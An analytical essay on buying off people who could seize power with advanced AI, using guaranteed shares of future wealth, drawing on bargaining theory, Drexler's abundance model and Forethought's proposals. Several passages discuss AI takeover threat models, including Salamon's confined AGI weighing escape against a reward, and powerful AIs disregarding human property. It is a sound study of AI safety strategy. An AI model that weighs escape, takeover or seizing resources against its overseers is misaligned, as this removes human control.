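# Buying off selfish power-holders with guaranteed shares of future wealth

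## When a ruler would accept payment to give up power

Paying a ruler to leave is an old practice. Independent India promised incomes to the princes who gave up their states, and in 2003 the Liberian president Charles Taylor accepted an offer of exile in Nigeria. Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now want to prepare a similar offer for whoever controls the most capable AI systems, because those people might permanently take over a state or the whole world. They suggest promising such people a small share of future wealth in exchange for leaving the rest alone. If AI multiplied the world's resources a thousandfold, as the engineer Eric Drexler supposes, one thousandth of the total would equal everything people have today, and a selfish person might well settle for that.

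Suppose a general commands his country's AI systems and thinks he could use them to seize the state permanently. The rest of the country offers him 1% of all the wealth it will ever have if he hands over the systems and steps down. The general is a power-holder, a person or small group that controls a state or an advanced AI system, or could soon seize such control. The offer is a buyout: wealth, safety or position in return for giving up power or not seizing it. His 1% is a guaranteed share, a fixed fraction of future resources that the others promise him whatever happens later. His outside option is what he expects to get if he refuses, which here is a good chance of owning everything and some chance of prison or death.

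### The acceptance condition

The general should accept if the share, discounted for the chance that nobody pays it, is worth at least as much to him as full control, discounted for the chance that he fails to win it. Write s for the share as a fraction of all resources, u(s) for its value to him, q for the chance that the others keep their promise, and p for the chance that a bid for control succeeds. Count failure as zero, and a broken promise as zero too. He accepts when

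q × u(s) ≥ p × u(1)

where u(1) is the value of having everything.

A lot depends on the shape of u. People have satiable preferences if a small part of the available resources meets almost all their wants. One way to write that down is u(s) = s/(s + 0.0001). With this function a ten-thousandth of all resources already gives half of the greatest satisfaction possible, and 1% gives about 99% of it. (The 0.0001 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured it in a general.)

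If his chance of winning is 90%, his outside option is worth about 0.9, since full control is worth 0.9999 to him. If he is certain that the others will pay, he needs a share with u(s) of about 0.9, which is 0.09%. The 1% offered is eleven times that. But a modest doubt about payment is enough to make him refuse. A 1% share is worth 0.99 to him if it arrives, so he refuses it if he thinks the chance of its arriving is below about 91%.

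A ruler with linear preferences, by contrast, values each further unit of resources as much as the last, so u(s) = s. He wants 90% of everything even from payers he trusts completely.

Offering the satiable general a larger share does little to overcome his doubts about being paid. Raising it from 1% to 10% lowers the reliability he demands only from 90.9% to 90.1%, and offering him the entire future lowers it to 90%. No share can be worth more to him than full control, so if he thinks the payers are less likely to keep their word than he is to win, no share will persuade him. The same is true of the linear ruler. Satiable preferences reduce the share needed for a buyout without making the promise more credible.

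The price also moves with the chance of winning:

| Chance of winning | Smallest share a satiable ruler takes if sure of payment | Chance of payment he needs to take 1% | Smallest share a linear ruler takes if sure of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.09% | 90.9% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.98% | 99.98% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 9.1% | none is enough | 99.9% |

A power-holder who is nearly sure of victory is no longer cheap to buy off, even if his tastes are very modest, because he faces almost no risk that the payment could insure him against. An offer is therefore much more likely to succeed while the outcome is still in doubt.

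The condition leaves out the cost of fighting, which favours a deal. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard illustration. Two parties are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each. Any split that gives each party more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. By the same reasoning, a linear general who puts the cost of a coup at a fifth of everything would accept 70% rather than 90%.

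Such a range leaves open where the deal will fall. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay on bargains between groups with different values, thinks the division should roughly follow each side's chance of winning. Read literally, that would give 90% of the future to a general with a 90% chance of winning, even if he is satiable and would have settled for less than a thousandth. He also has reason to ask for that much, because nobody can see his preferences directly and he can get more by pretending to want the galaxy when he wants only a palace. Fearon counts such private information, together with the incentive to misrepresent it, as one of the two main reasons why rational parties miss bargains that would suit them both.

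The p in the condition is also the ruler's own estimate, which may be badly wrong. In Fearon's example, if each side is sure of winning, each demands at least $80 of the $100, and no split satisfies both. Rulers are in a poor position to check their estimates. In a review of a book on the economics of dictatorship, the economist Bryan Caplan (1999) points out that repression leads most of a dictator's opponents to pose as supporters. A ruler surrounded by false supporters will probably set his price too high. Tomasik gives a commercial parallel. In 2010 the discount-coupon company Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google, and by 2012 the market valued it at less than that.

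Some people might also prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share of the same average size. Fearon's result assumes that leaders would take half of the stakes over an even chance of all or nothing. He compares a leader who would choose the gamble to a compulsive gambler, doubts that many such leaders have existed, and names Hitler as a possible example. Tomasik describes an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. For this agent, a brain made from half the matter in the universe has a quarter of the value of one made from all of it, so an even chance of everything is better than a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

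### Why a ruler who disarms cannot enforce the bargain

The analysis so far takes q as given. In most real cases q is low, for a reason that has little to do with the payers' honesty.

According to the Coase theorem, people with clear property rights and costless bargaining will reach an efficient deal whoever owns what to begin with. Applied to politics, this would mean that a harmful ruler never lasts, since his subjects could always pay him to leave and still come out ahead. Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2002) explains why this fails. In his model, a ruler can seize whatever citizens produce for the market, so they switch to less productive work that he cannot tax, and he collects only an income R from natural resources. Both sides could do better under a contract in which the ruler steps down and the citizens pay him slightly more than R every period. The citizens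 would then go back to producing for the market, which yields enough extra to cover the payment.

Acemoglu shows that this sort of bargain reaches the efficient result if either side can commit to its promises. If neither can, and nobody bases their behaviour on what happened before, the only equilibrium is the one they started in, where the ruler stays and takes everything within reach, and the citizens hide. The state enforces ordinary contracts, but here the ruler is selling control of the state itself, so no higher authority can enforce the deal. If he keeps power, he cannot commit to using it gently, and if he gives it up, he loses his only means of making anyone pay him. Acemoglu calls this a double commitment problem, meaning that neither side can make its promise believable because each could later break it.

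Repeated dealings partly solve this problem. Citizens can keep producing while the ruler taxes moderately and stop if he takes everything. Suppose the gain from cooperation is a tenth of output, ignoring natural resources. The threat to stop producing then restrains a ruler who values next year's income at least 90% as much as this year's. If he also faces a 5% chance each year of losing power to a rival, the threshold rises to nearly 95%, because a ruler who may lose power has less reason to protect his reputation. Better checks and balances, which let citizens replace a ruler who cheats, make moderation easier to sustain.

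This remedy works for a ruler who stays in power, but a buyout requires the ruler to give it up. Once the general has handed over the AI systems, he has nothing left to withhold if the payments stop. Fearon's two gunslingers face the same problem. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them. Repeating the game does not help, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is dead and cannot retaliate in the next round.

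Fearon's account of preventive war is an even closer parallel to a buyout. A state that expects to weaken may attack a rising rival now, even though both know each other's motives and both would prefer a settlement. It may do so even if it doesn't expect the rival to invade later, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once the rival is stronger. The rival cannot credibly promise not to use its new leverage. A ruler who accepts a buyout faces the same problem, except that he chooses to lose power and loses it almost at once.

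A rough calculation using Fearon's set-up shows how little upfront payment can achieve. Suppose the general values next year at 95% of this year. Holding everything forever is then worth 20 times as much to him as holding everything for one year, and a 90% chance of winning it in a fight is worth 18. If the others let him consume the country's whole output for a year before he disarms, and he expects nothing afterwards, their offer is worth 1. He would refuse it unless he would lose more than 17 from the fight itself. Real rulers do somewhat better than this, since they can move money abroad and live on it. But a share of the wealth that AI might one day create is about the worst case for payment in advance, because almost none of that wealth exists yet.

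Fearon sees a way around the problem when the sources of power can change hands gradually. In work on disputed territory, he found that war occurs only if even the smallest feasible transfer would suddenly and sharply raise one side's military chances. If land can be transferred in small enough pieces, the parties can keep adjusting. A buyout could copy this by repeatedly trading a little power for a little payment. It is doubtful that control of a decisive AI system can be divided this way. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states racing towards superintelligence and gives commitment problems more weight than private information as a cause of pre-emptive war.

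The laboratory study *The Political Coase Theorem* gives some support to the general claim. Players who had more ways to commit themselves reached better joint outcomes, even when committing meant handing political power to someone else. This suggests that people will give up power when promises made to them are binding, but the evidence is modest because players in a laboratory do not risk prison when a partner breaks a promise.

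### Rulers who want money and rulers who want power

The acceptance condition assumes that the ruler wants resources. The economist Ronald Wintrobe's *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990) bases a theory of dictatorship on the difference between rulers who do and rulers who do not. His tinpot dictator wants to stay in office as cheaply as possible and collect its fruits, which he lists as "palaces, Mercedes-Benzes, Swiss bank accounts". His totalitarian dictator maximises power over the population. Outsiders should be able to tell them apart, because when the economy declines, the tinpot represses more and the totalitarian represses less. Military dictatorships, which Wintrobe treats as a kind of tinpot, tend to be short and often hand power to civilians voluntarily.

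In a chapter with the same title in his later book, Wintrobe (1998) gives examples of each type, following a distinction that Jeane Kirkpatrick had drawn. He classes Somoza in Nicaragua, the Shah of Iran, Marcos in the Philippines and Noriega in Panama as tinpots, and the communist dictatorships and Nazi Germany as totalitarians, whose interventions in people's lives served utopian goals. Those goals matter for buyouts because an ideological ruler, who mainly wants the world arranged according to a doctrine, could in principle retire happily if his successor carried the doctrine out, while a ruler who loves power for itself could not.

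A buyout suits the tinpot better than the totalitarian because it offers him the benefits of office without the burden of staying in power. The totalitarian would have to give up power itself, which he wants far more than anything he would get in return.

Few rulers want only personal consumption, like Wintrobe's tinpot, or only power, like his totalitarian. Caplan describes the dictator in Wintrobe's book as maximising a weighted average of the two, with those types as the limiting cases, and by 2001 Wintrobe was working with four types in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*. Caplan also disputes the evidence for the typology. He objects that Wintrobe's reading of Soviet history, in which repression eased as the economy worsened, confuses the level of prosperity with its rate of growth. It seems safest to keep the idea of mixed motives and treat the predictions about repression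 as tentative.

A ruler who cares mostly about consumption may still refuse any payment if he also cares somewhat about power. Suppose the general puts a weight of 80% on consumption and 20% on power. Having all the wealth in the world but no power is worth about 0.8 to him, while a 90% chance of having both is worth about 0.9, so he refuses any payment, even a certain one. With an even chance of winning, he would sell for about 0.02% of all wealth. A general with good odds will therefore accept wealth alone only if he cares almost entirely about consumption. Otherwise the payers must also leave him some power, such as an office or a command, and then worry about how he will use it.

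### Three ways an offer can fail

A ruler who believes the payers and wants what they offer may still refuse because he expects to do better by trying to win. He may value each additional gain almost as much as the last, have a high chance of winning, or overestimate that chance. A larger share may persuade him to accept, as may anything that makes him less confident of winning, such as a credible threat.

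A large enough offer can also fail because the ruler does not believe it. He expects the payments to stop, or the prosecutors to arrive, once he has nothing left to bargain with. Raising the sum barely helps, as the arithmetic above showed. A guarantor who will still be strong after the ruler is weak helps more, as does a means of enforcement that he controls himself.

An offer can also fail because the ruler wants power, or the victory of a cause, and the payers are offering comfort. This problem is easy to confuse with a dispute over something that nobody can divide, like a throne. Fearon points out that rivals for a throne could in principle take turns or draw lots, and that Mafia families have allotted construction contracts by lottery. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible disputes are really commitment problems, which makes sense, since a lottery settles nothing unless the loser honours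 the draw. Better enforcement does not help, however, when the ruler doesn't want what is offered. If people hold a sacred value, one they refuse to trade for money or other material goods, a cash offer can even harden their refusal, though Tomasik notes that they seem readier to give way in return for a concession on another sacred value.

All of these reasons for refusing look the same from outside, because a ruler seldom gives his real one. The most useful historical cases are those in which someone changed the terms, by raising the sum, finding a stronger guarantor or offering a different kind of benefit, and the ruler had to answer again.

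## The argument that abundance makes a small share enough

The case for buying off AI's power-holders relies heavily on the expectation that AI will make the world vastly richer. Drexler (2018) turned that expectation into a simple model in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at a conference in London, and developed it in a later essay of the same name. The title plays on the economists' idea of a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

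### Two parties and a thousandfold expansion

Drexler begins with two parties, A and B, who divide a fixed stock of resources and hold half a unit each. Whatever A gains, B must lose, so their interests are directly opposed. He then assumes that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then as big an improvement as going from $100 million to $200 million.

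If the total grows by 50%, an equal split gives each party 0.75 units. A's gain in value is the natural logarithm (ln) of 0.75/0.5, about 0.41. If A instead takes 90% of the total, its gain is 0.99, more than twice as much, and B ends up with 0.15 units, down from 0.5. A therefore has a strong motive to take the larger share, which B has a strong motive to resist.

If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split gives each party 500 units, a utility gain of ln 1000, or 6.91. Taking 90% instead raises A's gain to ln 1800, or 7.50, which is less than a tenth more. B still gets 100 units, two hundred times what it started with, so even a very greedy division leaves both parties much richer.

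Drexler's next step is that "greed brings risk". A party that tries to take 90% provokes opposition, and a fight could destroy the growth for everyone. Let r be the chance that this happens and A is left with its original half unit, a gain of zero. Grabbing pays only if

(1 − r) × 7.50 > 6.91

which means that r must be below about 8%. The same calculation for other amounts of growth gives:

| Growth in total resources | A's gain from an equal split | A's gain from taking 90% | Risk of losing the growth below which taking 90% pays |
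|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.89 | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 7.8% |
| 1,000,000 times | 13.82 | 14.40 | 4.1% |

At 3.5% a year, the growth rate Drexler gives for the world economy, total resources grow a thousandfold in about two hundred years, but no ruler has had reason to consider two centuries of growth in a single decision. Drexler thinks AI could bring an expansion of that size within the period that leaders plan for, and that they would then see fighting over shares as foolish.

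The argument depends on leaders considering the whole expansion at once. A thousandfold increase is about seventeen successive increases of 50%. A leader who looks only one step ahead is each time in the situation described in the first row of the table, where grabbing is worth a risk of up to 59%. Drexler says in the essay that his argument assumes effectively a single decision about the whole change, and that a series of small decisions would be different.

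### How much work the logarithm does

With logarithmic utility, A gains 0.59 more from taking 90% than from an equal split in every row of the table, because the difference is ln 1.8 however large the total becomes. Abundance therefore doesn't reduce the extra value of taking 90%, and only increases what A stands to lose if the growth never comes.

The argument therefore depends on how much a power-holder loses if a grab fails. Suppose a fight settles who gets the larger share and does no other damage, so that the loser ends up with 10% of the enlarged total. A should then fight whenever its chance of losing is below about 27%, whether resources have grown by half or a millionfold. Drexler has in mind conflicts that endanger the growth itself, and he mentions global destruction. That fear is reasonable if two nuclear powers are racing to build advanced AI, but it is a weaker deterrent to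 someone who already commands a country's AI systems and could carry out a quiet coup that leaves the economy running.

The model also doesn't show that a tiny share is enough. Suppose a ruler with logarithmic utility starts with half a unit and has a 90% chance of winning everything, and keeps his half unit if he fails. To give up the attempt, he would demand about 47% of the total after thousandfold growth and about 23% after millionfold growth. At those odds, he would accept a tiny share only if his utility levelled off faster than the logarithm. With an even chance of winning, he would accept 2.2% and 0.07%. Drexler recommends aiming for an outcome that looks reasonably fair to the other parties, and offering one of them a thousandth falls far short of that.

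A footnote to Drexler's essay gives some reason to think that most people's wants level off as they get richer. Drexler imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption and considers two choices. The first is between staying at $100,000 and rising to $200,000, and the second is between $100 million and $200 million. Under logarithmic utility, the two differences are equal, but most people would care far more about the first. Drexler concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which a person judges it.

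The model can represent this with satiable preferences. Suppose A gets half of all possible satisfaction from ten times its starting wealth, so that the value of x units is x/(x + 5). The 5 is invented for illustration. After thousandfold growth, an equal split gives A 99.0% of possible satisfaction, and grabbing 90% gives it 99.4%. Grabbing is then worthwhile only if the risk of losing the growth is below about 0.5%, and the extra value of grabbing does shrink as resources grow.

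The footnote raises a problem for buyouts, though. If people judge outcomes relative to what they already have, a power-holder with a billion dollars may see little to gain from an offer that would astonish a schoolteacher.

### Wants that a small share can meet

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, had earlier asked the same question about AI systems. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had argued that AIs with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources, since resources help with almost any goal. Shulman (2010) responded in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* by considering AIs that could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be sure of winning. Such an AI faces the same choice as the general in the acceptance condition, so the less likely it is to win, the less reason it has to fight.

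Shulman suggests that if nobody can build reliably safe AIs, people should build ones that would be satisfied with few resources. He also suggests that people credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what such an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by force. Only the second proposal applies directly to human power-holders, because a country cannot design its generals' wants, although it has some say over who becomes a general.

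Anna Salamon gave the reasoning in more detail in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work that she described as mostly Shulman's. She imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities like a human's, that its makers have confined. If it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance that its makers will catch it and shut it down. If it cooperates, it gets a reward.

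Whether an AGI would cooperate in exchange for a small guaranteed share depends on how much it wants. Salamon considers an AGI that wants as many copies as possible of some genome, up to a limit n. If n is small enough to reach with a trillionth of the universe, the AGI prefers a certain trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole. If reaching n takes the whole universe, the 10% chance is worth a hundred billion times as much to the AGI as the certain trillionth.

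An AGI that would want far more resources than the universe contains may become cautious again. Salamon suggests that it might stake everything on a tiny chance that physics allows access to vastly more, perhaps through a wormhole. Having twice as much of the universe would not let it do twice as much useful physics, so a modest share might serve it nearly as well as a large one. The argument is ingenious, but it's hard to imagine a head of state reasoning this way.

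Salamon thinks most people are like the first AGI. She reports that most would choose a certain happy life in the United States over a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol years (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). She would take the gamble herself, but she expects that even people like her would refuse it if the chance were small enough. These answers are weak evidence about someone who has fought for power and won it, because the question is hypothetical and the people answering have never been close to ruling anything.

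She also points out that smaller promises are easier to believe, especially if the payer can keep them quickly. The acceptance condition does not make this advantage of modest offers obvious. If the satiable general from that calculation has an even chance of winning, cutting the offer from 1% to 0.1% of all wealth raises the reliability he needs from 50.5% to 55%. The smaller offer is then better if it makes him more than 4.5 percentage points surer of payment, which seems quite possible, since the payers have less to gain by cheating him. If his chance of winning is 90%, the reliability he needs rises from 90.9% to 99%, and cutting the offer is probably a mistake.

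Neither Shulman nor Salamon presents this as a complete answer. In the abstract for *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman offers it as an alternative to specifying the designers' values exactly, which is hard to do for early systems that have not yet learned the concepts involved. Salamon calls it an extra safety measure that nobody should want to rely on.

### From a share of wealth to a share of power

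Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, extend the point to governments and their citizens. They expect that if AI far surpasses human abilities, a small part of a much larger economy could almost fully satisfy many human values. Their example is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone alive. To provide it with 5% of world output, the world economy would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings.

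A very rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1% of its income. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that it might hardly matter whether such a state gives 0.1%, 1% or 10%, as long as it gives something. They make the same point about a planner who cares mostly about satisfying consumers' taste for meat and only slightly about animals. In a poor economy she permits factory farming because it is cheap, but in a rich enough economy even her slight concern leads her to end it.

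The share that a selfish person needs could be smaller still. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate of 10^18 to 10^20 stars within humanity's eventual reach. An egoist who would be content with a galaxy or two, at roughly 100 billion stars each, would need less than a millionth of the total. But he would have to wait for it, and someone who values each year at 95% of the one before gives only 0.6% of full weight to anything that arrives in a century. Bostrom and colleagues note that people may become more patient if they expect medicine to extend their lives greatly, but the prospect of a longer life also makes permanent rule more attractive.

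If a small share of abundant wealth would satisfy the general, it would also satisfy most of the people he might rule, so he can make the same offer in reverse and give them 0.1% of everything in exchange for control. If only resources matter, the two arrangements look almost equally good to everybody. Either way, one side has to trust the other's promise, which is Acemoglu's double commitment problem again. Abundance makes either promise easier to keep, but it gives no reason to prefer one arrangement to the other.

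For that reason it matters that Bostrom and colleagues also discuss sharing power. They think typical people have diminishing use for it, and that most would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Both options give power over one life on average, so the preference comes purely from caution. From this they argue for preserving a fairly wide distribution of power, at least enough for individuals to keep control of their own lives, perhaps through inalienable rights.

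People who attempt coups, however, are not typical. Anyone in a position to seize a state has probably passed up many chances to stop at a comfortable level of power. The process that produces power-holders probably favours people whose desire for more power declines slowly, or not at all, as they gain it.

### Rank and near-certain victory

Growth cannot raise everyone's rank. If A and B each want to be richer than the other, even a thousandfold expansion cannot satisfy both. Drexler answers that growth can at least preserve the present order while making everyone better off: the billionaires stay on top and build starships, and the world's poor stay at the bottom but have orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy people who are content with their present rank, but it offers nothing to those who want to rise, which is what most of the power-holders who worry advocates of buyouts want.

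Even so, a guaranteed share can give a power-holder high rank. If ten billion people split the remaining 99% equally, a general with 1% of all resources would have about a hundred million times as much as any one of them, which should be enough for him to feel superior. It is harder to satisfy several power-holders who each insist on having more than the others, such as the leaders of two rival states. Drexler also treats the desire for power over other people separately and says it "remains problematic" even with great abundance.

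A power-holder who is almost sure to win is hard to buy off, as the acceptance condition showed, and Salamon sees the same limit on trade with AIs. The technology that creates the abundance may itself put a ruler in that position. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the first party to develop superintelligent AI might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and how automated security and surveillance could let a regime stay in power without support from the wider elite or the public. A power-holder might therefore be most confident of winning just when the wealth to pay for the buyout appears.

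Satiable preferences weaken this objection without removing it. On a scale where 1 is the greatest satisfaction possible, the satiable general with a 99.9% chance of victory values a bid for power at 0.999 and a certain 1% share at 0.990. He should refuse the share, but the difference is less than a hundredth of the scale. A dislike of bloodshed or a little concern for other people, like that of the planner who ends factory farming, could easily outweigh it. A grudge could push him the other way. When either choice would nearly satisfy someone's material wants, motives unrelated to wealth matter more than the size of the offer.

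### Whether a promised share would survive

A share of future resources is worth something only if a system that honours such claims still exists. Property rights today depend on courts and police, which ultimately rely on force. The Aztecs' gold did them little good against the Spanish, who had better weapons. An AI far more capable than any government, or a small group that controls such an AI, would have no obvious need to respect existing ownership claims. It might not even have to break the law, since it could persuade people to sign their property away.

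The usual reply is that strong parties often respect weaker ones' property because the convention is useful to them. In the biologists' game Hawk–Dove, two animals compete for a prize, and each can fight or back down. Animals that follow the rule "fight if you got here first, otherwise retreat" do better than those that always fight or always yield, but only if injury does more harm than the prize does good. If it does less, the animals that always fight do best. Powerful AIs might well settle on rules of ownership among themselves, because a war between them would be very damaging. They would have no such reason to extend the rules to humans, just as people respect one another's fences but not the boundaries that dogs mark.

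A guaranteed share looks safer if humans keep control of the AI. The people who control it could divide resources among themselves and build the next generation of systems to enforce the division. Each system would obey its owner within his portion and leave the other portions alone. If that worked, a share could become more secure than any property is now. But the shares would probably go to the people who controlled the AI, and an outsider with a certificate for a share would have to hope that they included him.

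Bostrom and colleagues warn that agreements may fray in a period of very rapid change, and that even the richest and most careful investors could lose their positions, especially if others violate contracts and property rights on a large scale. They also think that more reliable ways of making commitments may become possible. The risk of such losses favours a guaranteed share over ordinary wealth, because a fixed fraction of everything keeps its value whichever company or country comes out ahead. But whoever comes out ahead must agree to pay that share, and they may never have signed the original agreement.

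The risk that AI escapes human control altogether is not in itself a reason for the general to refuse a buyout. A 30% chance of that makes his guaranteed share worth 30% less to him, but it reduces the value of controlling the state by the same proportion, since he would lose that too. He should be less willing to accept if a risk affects only the share, such as a successor government refusing to pay. If his own bid for power would make a loss of control more likely, perhaps because he would have to rush, that is a reason to accept.

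### Why coups might lose their appeal

Some people accept most of these objections and still expect abundance to make coups rarer, at least in rich democracies. The closer people are to satisfying their selfish wants, the less they can gain from taking over the state, and they still risk prison if a coup fails. Someone with a trillion dollars, for example, has little left to buy. The favourite example of such a country is Norway, which became very rich from oil without becoming noticeably less democratic. One can imagine it sharing even far larger revenues widely enough that its poorest citizens would be better off than most rich people elsewhere.

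But Norway is only one case, and oil provides far less than the 95% of national income that AI might one day supply in some countries. Norway's government also needs its people as workers and soldiers, which gives them power over it that they might lose if machines did both jobs. Coups can also have motives other than greed. A faction that expects its rivals to persecute it will want power for protection, and more wealth won't reassure it if its rivals are getting richer too.

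Drexler recognises that much depends on this. In the essay he argues that people could build stable defences even if resources were very unequally divided, so that one party's wealth need not threaten another's safety, but he leaves the detailed case for later work. Without such defences, a frightened power-holder has good reason to keep control of the army, however large a share they are offered.

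## Proposals to divide the future by agreement in advance

Two rivals who fear each other could both keep their armies and still agree now on how to divide the wealth that AI may create later. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out a detailed version in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). The proposal is mainly meant for the United States and China, though Forethought thinks companies, smaller states or individuals could make similar deals. The two powers would accept a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise win a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly everything.

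Each side gives up its chance of getting everything and no longer risks ending up with almost nothing. Unlike the offer to the general, this agreement does not require either side to step down.

*Carving up the future* describes an early example, the treaty in which Spain and Portugal divided the Americas between them. They finished negotiating it within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493. They had no maps, and nobody could yet be sure that he had found a new continent.

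### Why sign before knowing who will win

In Forethought's example, two powers each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one ends up with 10,000 units and the other with 1. Each power's utility is the logarithm of its resources, as in Drexler's model.

At even odds, the gamble is worth the average of log₁₀ 10,000, which is 4, and log₁₀ 1, which is 0. The average is 2, the value of 100 units for certain. An agreement could give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much. More generally, a power with a chance p of winning should accept any guaranteed amount above 10^(4p) units. The smallest acceptable shares are then:

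| Chance that the US would win | Smallest share the US accepts | Smallest share China accepts | Share left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 39.8% | 0.03% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 63.1% | 0.02% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 0.01% | 8.8% |

Both powers prefer an equal split to the gamble as long as the American chance lies between about 8% and 92%.

These figures depend on how badly the loser fares, and in Forethought's example the loser keeps only a tenth of what it has today. If the loser instead kept 1,000 units and the winner got 9,000, each side would want 3,000 units to give up the gamble at even odds, leaving 40% of the total to bargain over. Two powers with linear preferences would gain nothing from the deal except avoiding the losses from the struggle.

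Forethought argues that both sides should sign an agreement as early as possible, even if one already leads. Today's odds are the best estimate of tomorrow's, but news will shift them in either direction, and the surplus from a deal shrinks more when the odds become lopsided than it grows when they even out. If the odds start even and then move to 90% for one side, the surplus falls from 98% to 60%.

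The leader still has some reason to hold out. Suppose the US has an 80% chance, both sides expect next year's news to move it to 70% or 90% with equal likelihood, and they would split the surplus equally whether they signed now or then. Signing now gives the US 5,789 units, but it values waiting as much as 6,091 certain units. China would still gain by offering the US 6,091 units now, because it would keep 3,909 and values waiting at only 3,759.

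Signing a year earlier therefore saves about 150 units, or 1.5% of the total. This small gain assumes the two would still sign a year later. The stronger reason to sign early is that one side might win outright in the meantime. Forethought also relies on the Coase theorem for the side payment, and Acemoglu's objection applies here too, because the payment works only if each side can believe the other's promise.

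### How AI might hold the parties to it

No court can make the United States and China keep an agreement, and a power that could take everything by breaking it would hardly worry about its reputation. Forethought suggests several kinds of enforcement, which could work together.

One proposal is for both powers to grow in step, keeping roughly the balance they started with. If one grew too fast, the other would retaliate. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The American and Soviet arms treaties worked in a similar way, with satellites and inspectors to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. The equivalent for AI would be to let each power keep some means of disabling the other's systems.

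The two sides need not stay exactly equal in power for the agreement to hold. In Forethought's example, a power that holds 5,000 units and would fall to 1 unit if a breach failed should break the agreement only when its chance of success exceeds 92%. A power that values resources linearly should break it when that chance exceeds about 50%. The bigger worry, which Forethought acknowledges, is that a power might assemble the decisive technology in secret.

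The balance would also have to cover space. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives the example of a country that seizes unowned resources in the solar system. It might gain a billion times the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and then outgrow its rivals without fighting anyone.

Each power could also bind itself. It could authorize AI systems to retaliate against a breach even when retaliation would no longer benefit it. Forethought compares this to the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system meant to launch a nuclear counterstrike after the leadership had died, but an AI could answer a small breach with a small penalty. Each power could also install systems that would damage its own side if it cheated. The other side's inspectors would then have to determine what those systems would do, which may be as hard as finding a secret weapon.

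The most ambitious suggestion is a military that both powers build together and AI systems control. Any human enforcer strong enough to police two great powers would be worth capturing. Forethought hopes that a jointly designed AI could have motives that are easy to check and impossible to tamper with. Before the powers could trust such an enforcer, people would have to solve AI alignment, the problem of giving an AI the motives they intend. If they did, the general could hand over his weapons and still have a strong enforcer protecting his share.

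A more modest agreement could be temporary and cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. But as the agreement neared its end, both sides would race for a better bargaining position, and the stronger side would get better terms. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, though more hopeful than not, and adds that leaders may find the best mechanisms too strange to rely on.

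### What counts against signing early

Forethought mainly worries that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. The law stops children from taking on debt for the same reason. Someone who loses a bet may later realize that it was foolish when they made it, not just unlucky. For example, someone might sell a claim to future resources because they cannot imagine using it, and later think of many uses.

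In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the economy.

Some early deals would concentrate ownership even if everyone understood them. Forethought describes Annie, who has linear preferences, and Bob, who has logarithmic ones. Each has an equal chance of ending up with 100 units, if the economy turns out large, or 10, if it turns out small. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the economy is large, and she agrees to pay him 8 if it is small. Before the deal, Bob's prospects were worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and Annie's were worth 55 to her. The deal raises those values to 35.5 and 66, but in the large economy Annie owns nearly twice as much as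 Bob. If many people made such deals, those with satiable preferences would sell much of their wealth in a large economy to those with linear ones.

It isn't clear that courts would enforce these contracts. A third party can hold money that already exists, but not wealth that doesn't exist yet, and common-law courts generally don't let people sign away income from a contract that hasn't been made. If governments auctioned the stars, people could bet their present wealth and buy stars with the winnings. If they instead gave every citizen a tradable certificate for a few stars, the certificates might be worth far more than all existing wealth, and any sizable deal would have to promise certificates before they were issued. If nobody could transfer a claim, people could trade only political influence.

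Forethought suggests testing whether people understand an agreement before they sign it, allowing agreements that were plainly unwise at the time to be cancelled, and capping how much of a future claim a person can stake, perhaps at 10%. Each safeguard would also block some good deals. Forethought would start with a few of the most promising kinds of agreement, above all resource-sharing between great powers, because it would leave power less concentrated.

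The basic case for early deals is that everyone who signs expects to gain and nobody else suffers. The second claim is doubtful when two states divide everything. Spain and Portugal both gained from the Treaty of Tordesillas, but they did not consult the people who already lived in the Americas.

### Sharing benefits, sharing control, or stopping

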